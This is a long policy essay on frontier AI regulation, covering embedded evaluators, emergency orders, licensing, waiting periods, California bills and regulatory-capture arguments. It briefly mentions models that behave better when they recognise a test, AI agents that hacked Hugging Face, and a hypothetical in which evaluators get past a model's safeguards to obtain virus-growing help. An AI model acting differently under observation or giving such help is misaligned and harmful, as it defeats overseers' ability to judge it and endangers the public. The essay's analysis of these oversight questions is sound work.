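The FAA lets employees of approved manufacturers do much of the work of certifying an aircraft on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The aircraft's new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

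The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. Hadfield and Clark argue that FAA supervision was badly underfunded, and repeated warnings from government inspectors before the crashes support this claim.

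Neither design for AI copies this arrangement, since the testers would not be the developer's employees. But a regulator that relied on evaluators' reports could lose the ability to check them, as the FAA did. The Boeing case also shows that changing who pays has limits, because an honest evaluator with a fixed fee can still miss a danger if the company hides the relevant facts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

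Embedded evaluators are meant to make such facts harder to hide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with Amodei that tests just before release come too late. It also argues for looking beyond the finished model, because much of the danger depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in getting more access.

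In October, Anthropic started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR decides what to publish, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

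Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models under a partnership that the two companies announced in December 2025. Accenture may still do careful work, but an agency licensing evaluators would have to decide whether a business partner can be independent.

METR's first report on this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. With embedded access, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

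METR had secured the right to tell readers when redactions affected important findings, and it used that right where a captive evaluator might have kept quiet. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could at least tell the public whether it agreed.

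Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

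The last point is the most serious. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. Pooled funding wouldn't help much. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so it probably depends more on their permission than on their money. A legal right of access, such as the one the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, would address that dependence directly. Social ties between staff are a harder problem, because few people outside this small community have the necessary skills.

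### The White House Accord

In September, President Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extends outside checks to companies that have been less eager for them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary terms on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic already had outside evaluators when the White House set its deadlines, but some of the other companies may have more to change.

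Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Its minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. Stan reports that each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then, which is a weaker commitment than the other four.

The deadlines are oddly ordered, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no finished standards to audit against for another month. Each company also has its own internal standards, so two companies could pass their audits by meeting quite different requirements. And each company chooses its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

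Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding accord would stop a company from dropping its auditor after a bad report, but the company could still hire a lenient one. To prevent that, the government would have to set common standards and either choose the auditors or have someone repeat a sample of their work.

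## Should government be able to block a release or a training run?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to stop its training or release. A government could fine the developer afterwards, ask a court to order a halt, order one itself, or require a licence beforehand.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model that would help an amateur make a nerve agent. If government can only impose fines, the developer may launch the model and pay the fine later. If officials need a court order, they have to convince a judge before they can stop the launch. If an agency can issue its own order, it can stop the launch at once, and the developer has to go to court to restart it. Under a licensing law, the launch is illegal until officials approve it.

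Today, governments' usual power over AI developers is to fine them. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, claiming it failed to secure and monitor the agents that hacked Hugging Face. A judgment might make OpenAI more careful, but it would come long after the attack.

The powers also differ in who must provide evidence. A developer needs evidence of safety to get a licence, whereas officials using the other powers need evidence of danger to stop a release. When tests of an AI model are too weak to provide either, as they often are, the model stays off the market under a licensing law but can be released under the other powers.

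### The commerce secretary's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act is best known for its audits, but Section 8 of the U.S. House bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. Congress therefore had a proposal for a power over training runs four months before Amodei asked for one.

The secretary could use it only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

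The secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can skip the warning. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the case. A provisional order ends after 45 days at most unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. Final orders last 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean ten years in prison.

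No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would also run the hearing. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. That is about as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay to its next model.

Judges could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so they would ask whether the secretary had good reasons for it rather than whether they agreed with it. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published methods for making one, so a secretary who never published any would not have to produce an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to publish methods.

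The section would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. So officials could not cite such a risk to repeat the June export ban on two Anthropic models. They could still impose export controls if they gave another reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from foreign rivals.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, but it would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

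### An Anthropic-style case, from evaluation to court

Anthropic's June framework lists four violations that would allow an agency to act. The first three are failing to publish the required reports or evaluation, hiring an unqualified or biased evaluator, and giving the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

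The agency could then seek a fine or bar the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. Read literally, that ban applies to the developer's next models and not to the one that failed. In extreme cases the agency could restrict a model already in use. None of these remedies requires approval before a launch.

Suppose a company called Alder tests its new model, Heron. On 1 February it puts Heron on sale and publishes a report of the results, which rates the biological risk as low. On 20 February Alder's independent evaluator disputes that rating in a published review. The evaluator's staff got past Heron's safeguards in two hours, and the model then gave them substantial help with growing a dangerous virus.

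The agency checks that the evaluator was qualified and independent, and that the review found a significant risk of catastrophe. It doesn't ask whether its own officials agree with the finding. Because the danger is imminent, the agency uses a provisional remedy, an option Anthropic suggests. On 24 February it orders Alder to switch off Heron's help with virology for everyone except approved laboratories. It also sues, because the order will end after a set period, say 30 days, unless a court upholds it.

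In court, Alder argues that a real amateur would need two weeks, not two hours, to get past the safeguards. It also points out that a rival's model with the same test scores is still on sale without restrictions. The judge may struggle to assess the first argument but can check the second by comparing the two evaluation records. If the agency ignored an equally bad finding against the rival, Alder should win, because Anthropic's suggestions include equal treatment for equally capable models. If the rival's safeguards held, Alder will probably lose. If it loses, it adds a better filter, the evaluator repeats the attack, and the restriction ends if the filter works.

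Now suppose the evaluator had found nothing, but a government weapons scientist was sure it had missed something. Under the limits Anthropic suggests, the agency couldn't act on the scientist's opinion. This protects Alder from an official with a grudge, but it leaves the most important judgment to an evaluator that Alder may have chosen. The limits would be safer if someone other than Alder assigned the evaluators, or if a finding by CAISI also counted.

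Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill in October that would give the government a narrower power. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says the bill would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, and that critics accused it of letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says only the Commerce Department could in effect stop a model. Both restrictions resemble those in the FRONTIER Act.

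The criticism about deaths is a little unfair, because existing state laws use similar figures and apply them to foreseeable harm. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because a model that helps design an uncontrollable successor over the next year may not pose an imminent risk until it is too late to intervene.

### Stopping a model before it is finished

Amodei's November outline deals with slower dangers by setting conditions on development itself. A developer could pass certain capability thresholds only if its safety and security had improved to match. A threshold might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and the required safeguard might be security good enough to keep a criminal gang from stealing the weights.

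Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can test them. If a copy reached the threshold in week six of a ten-week run and the security wasn't ready, the developer would have to pause training until it was. The developer wouldn't need permission to start the run. But a half-trained model often can't use tools well yet, so a test in week six might miss an ability that appears in week nine.

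Amodei also wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for its own AI research. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems before the model could pass them on to its successor, and each round of self-improvement would take longer. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

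These waits might delay dangerous AI less than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the research group AI Futures Project to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, or far more capable than people. In their forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed that date by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

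The exact figures depend on assumptions about how much AI can speed up research, which nobody can check yet. The small effect is easier to believe, because a laboratory that can't use its newest model will use the previous one, which is nearly as good.

Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes six more generations of models might be enough to reach very dangerous capabilities. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He wants development to stop altogether. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

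The waiting period seems more useful for giving testers time than for slowing developers down. Two months is about twice the 30 days allowed under Trump's executive order, while 14 days may be too short for a difficult evaluation.

The rule would be hard for outsiders to check. An engineer who asked the new model to fix a bug in the training software would be breaking the rule, and nobody outside the company would know. Safety and capability research also use much of the same code. Embedded evaluators could check the company's records of who used the model and for what, which is one reason Amodei's proposals work better together than separately.

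### California's two bills

On 7 December, California legislators introduced two bills that would turn much of this into state law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, which would strengthen S.B. 53. Frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain a serious incident.

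AB 1 would also shorten the deadline for reporting such incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether S.B. 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

The other bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would slow development directly. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). These developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for that research. They would also have to wait before using a new model to automate the research, though they could sell the model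 in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

Under SB 27, the wait starts at the last change to the model's weights, so a developer couldn't finish the wait with a harmless version and then improve it. But a company that updates its model every week would have to keep an unchanged copy for research, because every update would restart the wait.

The limit on computing power would affect companies differently. Suppose companies could use at most 50% of their chips for research. A company that already uses half its chips to serve customers wouldn't have to change anything. A laboratory with no products might use 95% of its chips for research and would have to cut that almost in half. A company with five times as many chips as its rival could still do five times as much research. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon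 supports other parts of the bill but worries about this limit.

White says developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could also limit model deployment. Mowshowitz says the bill might eventually allow limits on capability, and the government would decide how those limits changed over time.

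SB 27's limits are due to start on 1 April 2027, less than three months after the session begins in earnest. Ordinary California bills take effect the January after they pass, so meeting that date would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Federal law could block parts of both bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which followed that draft, overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would probably block AB 1's embedded evaluators, but SB 27's main provision, a limit on research computing, might survive because it falls outside those three categories.

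Some legislators want to go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A developer can satisfy a licensing authority by making its model safer, but doing so would not lift a ban. The list of traits also matters a great deal. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority.

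| Proposal | Power | Who would use it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 (law) | Fine | State attorney general | A large developer breaks the disclosure rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Fine or court order | Federal and state attorneys general | A developer breaks its duties |
| | Agency order | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's June framework | Fine, court order or agency order, as lawmakers choose | A government agency | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk |
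| Amodei's November outline | Block on release, training or internal use | Government | Capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards |
| AB 1 | Agency order | California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergencies such as a serious safety incident |
| SB 27 | Research limit and waiting period; agency order | The same office | The first two apply automatically |
| Hassabis's second stage | Licence, in effect | Standards body | Before any frontier model goes on sale |
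| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban | Federal government | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits |

### The case for a licence

The first full case for approval in advance came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed until after release, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and that others may soon steal or copy the model.

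If all of this is true, a regulator that waits for harm will usually be too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety standards, a way to enforce them, and compulsory reporting to government. One enforcement option they discussed was requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one, but they warned that licensing could reduce competition and help industry capture the regulator.

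Altman asked for licensing in May of that year, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in September. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict control over who may build powerful models would concentrate power in governments and a few companies. He argued that this might be more dangerous than wide access.

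Some of the original authors later put more weight on other measures. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommended that regulators begin with broad principles, supervise developers closely and write specific rules as they learn more. A detailed licensing test would come late. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which Anderljung co-wrote, argues that controlling AI development gets harder as more developers become able to build dangerous models, so society also has to prepare for those models. Licensing might, for instance, delay a dangerous model by a year while hospitals improve their computer security.

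### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already need approval. Each of these industries has a measurable standard that took decades to develop.

| Product | What the authority approves | Main standard | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The design, its production and each aircraft | A failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours | Often five to nine years for a new design |
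| Drug | One product for stated uses | Controlled trials show that benefits outweigh risks | Years of trials, then a review of about six to 12 months; estimates of total cost run from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion per approved drug, including failures |
| Nuclear plant | The design, site and operator | Serious damage to the reactor core less than about once in 10,000 years of operation | NuScale spent over $500 million preparing one design application, and the technical review took more than three years |
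| Frontier model | No American authority approves models | None agreed | Tests usually take days or weeks |

Engineers show that an aircraft meets the standard by measuring how often each part fails and calculating the failure rate of the whole system, because flying a billion hours would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of software that depends on a single sensor.

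Unlike aircraft, frontier models don't have parts with known failure rates. Many of their failures also come from people who are trying to cause them, such as hackers who look for the weakest point in a safeguard and tell others how to exploit it. Attackers can automate a million attempts, so an attack that works only once in a million tries may still succeed.

Drug trials are a better model for some AI risks. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices by randomly giving some access to it and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do on safe laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. But the researchers can't test the real weapon, and no law defines how much help is too much. Patients also knowingly accept a drug's risks for its possible benefits, whereas the victims of an engineered virus get no benefit from the chatbot that helped make it.

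The time a review takes is also a problem. A ten-month review could approve a model after the laboratory had built several better ones. People who want a slowdown might consider the delay an advantage, though a review is an inefficient way to slow development.

Nuclear licensing is the closest match for control over training, because a company needs permission before it builds a reactor. It also shows that requiring permission can do harm. The United States has built few reactors since the 1980s, though safety rules are only one reason. Some of the electricity that more reactors would have produced came from coal, whose pollution kills people every year. A licensing authority gets blamed for an accident at a plant it approved but rarely for deaths that an unbuilt plant would have prevented. An AI authority would have the same incentive to refuse a model that might help find new medicines.

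### When the tests are unreliable

Critics of both licensing and blocking say that evaluations can't prove a model safe. Suppose a regulator tests 200 models over five years, ten of them dangerous. Its test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The regulator will stop seven dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and clear three dangerous ones.

Under a licensing law, those three would have official approval, and customers might trust them more than they should. If the government had no power to block releases, all ten dangerous models would reach the public. An unreliable test is still worth having if the dangers are large enough, but developers should be able to get a quick retest.

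It also favours a power to block over a full licence for now. An evaluator who has made a model help with a virus has strong evidence of danger, while one who tried for a month and failed has only weak evidence of safety. A power to block relies on evidence of danger, which is what evaluations are best at providing. It will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, but licensing would catch those only if the authority refused models simply because it was uncertain about them.

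### Misuse of the power

A government that can block a model can also use the threat of blocking it to pressure the company. An official might hint that a review would go faster if the company changed what its chatbot tells people about the president. The company may well agree, and no court would hear about it. The administration's interventions in the summer of 2026 showed that officials can achieve a lot just by asking.

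The FRONTIER Act's safeguards are mostly procedural. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of any order, publish final orders with limited redactions, and lift an order once the danger had passed. These rules help after an order is issued but do little about private threats to issue one.

Anthropic's limits on discretion would make officials' threats less convincing, because officials couldn't act without a listed violation. A law could also require a public record of contacts between officials and developers about pending models. Neither measure would stop a government willing to ignore the law, but such a government could already use export controls, contracts or tax audits against a company.

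### Newcomers and foreign rivals

A licensing requirement also favours companies that already have approved products. During a ten-month review, an established developer can support itself with sales of its older models. A newcomer that spends $10 million a month would use up $100 million before it could sell anything.

An emergency order affects only the company that receives it, so it does much less harm to newcomers as a group. SB 27's limits would mainly burden the largest developers, so Mowshowitz argues that it is strange to call the bill a favour to them. A smaller laboratory could rent one of their new models and use it for research while its maker waited.

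Most of these rules wouldn't cover foreign developers. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would be more than half the average seven-month American lead over China that Epoch AI has measured. But the lead wouldn't shrink by the full four months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

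Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. It is probably substantial for companies that rely on copying and small for those that can make their own advances. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that tighter controls on chips could protect it.

A permanent limit on capability would be harder to defend this way, because even a slow rival eventually catches up. Such a limit would need an agreement with China and a way to check compliance. So far, according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

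## How have the companies' calls been received, and is the charge of regulatory capture sound?

Few people outside the companies have welcomed their requests for regulation without reservations. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals. Hassabis's plan was better received in July. According to The Information, Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya praised it, though it was easy to praise because its first stage is voluntary.

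The critics disagree with one another at least as much as with the companies. Some want less regulation and others want more, and people on both sides accuse the companies of regulatory capture.

### What each camp objects to

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, Sacks attacked Hoffman's political funding, and Elon Musk sided with Sacks. Amodei published a statement to correct what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

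Sacks argues that the makers of small custom models can't absorb fixed compliance costs. According to EconoTimes, he has also claimed that specialised models put pressure on closed ones by being cheaper and faster. If he is right about both, rules that burdened small models would protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2023 that AI executives wanted a cartel, with government shielding them from start-ups and open-source developers.

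Critics of corporate power worry instead about the companies' commercial interests. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but expects commercial pressure to win. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He expects embedded evaluators to fail because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

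Conservatives who distrust regulation tend to agree with Sacks. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argues that an audit costs a large company little relative to its size, while legal liability grows with the harm its products do. He thinks it telling that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and didn't mention product liability. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects only to the term, because companies don't need to capture rules that were their own idea. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its own revenue keeps accelerating.

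Erickson's point about liability is a good test, but Anthropic mostly passes it. Its June framework ruled out immunity for companies that comply, and Amodei repeated in November that regulation should not weaken liability. Mowshowitz quotes that passage and strongly agrees with it.

Safety advocates generally want what Amodei wants and much more. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, welcomed the outside evaluators in a June draft of the House bill but wanted states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

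Members of Congress don't divide neatly by party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that draft, and two more members of each party supported it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called its override of state law a "non-starter". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. A federal bill can therefore lose votes from members who think it too strong as well as those who think it too weak.

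### What the public thinks

Polls show broad support for regulation and little trust in government or AI companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In the same survey, 62% had little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

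In spring 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question combined data security with safety, so many people may have been thinking of their bank details rather than engineered viruses.

Both surveys predate the companies' requests of 2026, and neither question covered whether small developers should follow the same rules as large ones. The surveys do suggest that a company could win some public approval by asking for regulation, which is another possible motive for the requests.

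### The argument in full

People usually state the capture charge in a sentence, but it needs five claims to be true:

1. Compliance costs a large developer about as much as a small one.
2. The rule covers firms that compete with the large developer, or soon might.
3. Some of those firms shrink, give up or never start, and the large developer gains more from this than it spends on compliance.
4. The large developer asked for the rule, or shaped it, for that reason.
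5. The public would be better off with a different rule or none.

The gain in the third claim doesn't have to be big. Suppose a company with $80 billion in annual revenue pays $50 million a year to comply with a rule. It comes out ahead if weaker competition adds more than that, about 0.06% of revenue, to its profit. Large firms can therefore profit even from rules that hurt their rivals only slightly. But if the rule covers none of its rivals, the company loses $50 million a year.

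Three works on regulation help make the charge testable. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He said they want the state to subsidize them, control the entry of new rivals, control substitutes and complements, and fix prices. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

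If Stigler's account fits AI, we should expect the leading developers to ask for licences or other barriers to entry, try to restrict cheaper substitutes such as open-weight models, and resist exemptions for small rivals. We should also expect them to be mostly on the same side. But Stigler also argued that small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them, so some exemptions may survive even in a captured system.

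Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. In his example, Baptists campaign to ban Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers quietly benefit because the ban closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can please both groups while talking only about morality. Yandle's theory suggests that safety groups and AI companies will agree on the aim of a law, and that the companies' interests will appear in the details of enforcement, which attract less attention.

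Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They complain that people infer capture just because an industry likes a rule. They say anyone trying to prove capture should state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause it. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules on itself instead of using them to keep others out. Sacks accuses the AI companies of using rules to keep others out, while safety advocates are more worried about corrosive capture, and evidence for one charge can be evidence against the other.

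### Would the rules reach small custom models?

The scope clauses mostly contradict Sacks's claim about small custom models, which depends on the second step of the argument. The start-up in the earlier comparison that fine-tunes a downloaded model uses about one two-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP. Nearly all custom models in banks, hospitals and law firms would fall outside Anthropic's June framework on both computation and the developer's finances.

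He put the point more carefully in October, after Anthropic's draft bill became public. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would be right about a law with no financial test, because a training run of that size costs roughly $14 million at the prices used earlier, which many start-ups can afford. But Anthropic says its draft carries out the June framework, and a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue is not a start-up in the usual sense.

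California's AB 1 comes closer to what he fears, because its lower compute threshold would also apply to the duties that have no revenue test. So a small laboratory that trains its own large model could have to do some compliance work, but a bank that adapts somebody else's model still wouldn't.

Sacks's objection applies best to Hassabis's proposal, which could cover even a lightly modified copy of a strong open-weight model. Yet Sacks has responded more favorably to that proposal than to Anthropic's framework.

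The capture argument would be stronger if it left out the custom models and focused on laboratories that are catching up, because an exemption for small companies ends just as one of them becomes a serious rival. Paperwork alone probably wouldn't stop such a company, but a long wait for approval could. Hassabis's compulsory second stage and the old idea of a licensing agency are therefore more open to the charge than an annual audit is.

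### What the companies did in the states

A company that wants regulation to keep out competitors would be expected to support strong laws, while one that wants light regulation would oppose or weaken them. At least until 2026, AI companies did more to weaken laws than to promote ones that would keep competitors out.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 (2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
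| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked for relief from state rules |
| California S.B. 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Complained in June that it was too broad, then supported it in December | Supported it in December |
| Illinois bills (2026) | Supported S.B. 315; opposed S.B. 3444 | Supported S.B. 3444 |
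| Federal preemption (2026) | Narrow in June, broad in the October draft, narrow in November | Only alongside binding federal rules |

In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state regulator from S.B. 1047 and to focus the bill on punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of the changes in August. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill throughout and said that the federal government should handle the matter.

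*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critical forum post, describes Anthropic's lobbying on S.B. 1047, RAISE and the European rules as a systematic attempt to weaken or kill strong laws. That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for S.B. 53 and for the Illinois audit requirement. Anthropic's conduct on RAISE also weakens Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. When Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised that bill in June 2025, he complained, among other things, that its fines could endanger smaller companies, a concern that a company hoping to burden small rivals would be unlikely to raise.

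Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote, but said it would prefer a federal law. 404 Media links Sacks's attacks that autumn to this endorsement and to Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban. The law Sacks objected to imposed its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

OpenAI's record fits the corrosive kind of capture better. The Illinois bill it supported in April 2026, S.B. 3444, would have shielded developers that had published safety reports from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. In 2025 its lawyers also subpoenaed Encode, a three-person safety charity that had campaigned for S.B. 53, and asked for messages about the bill. OpenAI said the subpoena concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk and whether he was funding its critics. Even if so, a group that small might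 reasonably have felt some pressure to keep quiet.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, well above their 2024 spending. Meta spent about $26 million, but it lobbies on many issues besides AI safety, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the companies asking for frontier rules were not the biggest spenders.

Campaign donations are larger in total and more clearly about AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen Horowitz was the other main backer. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

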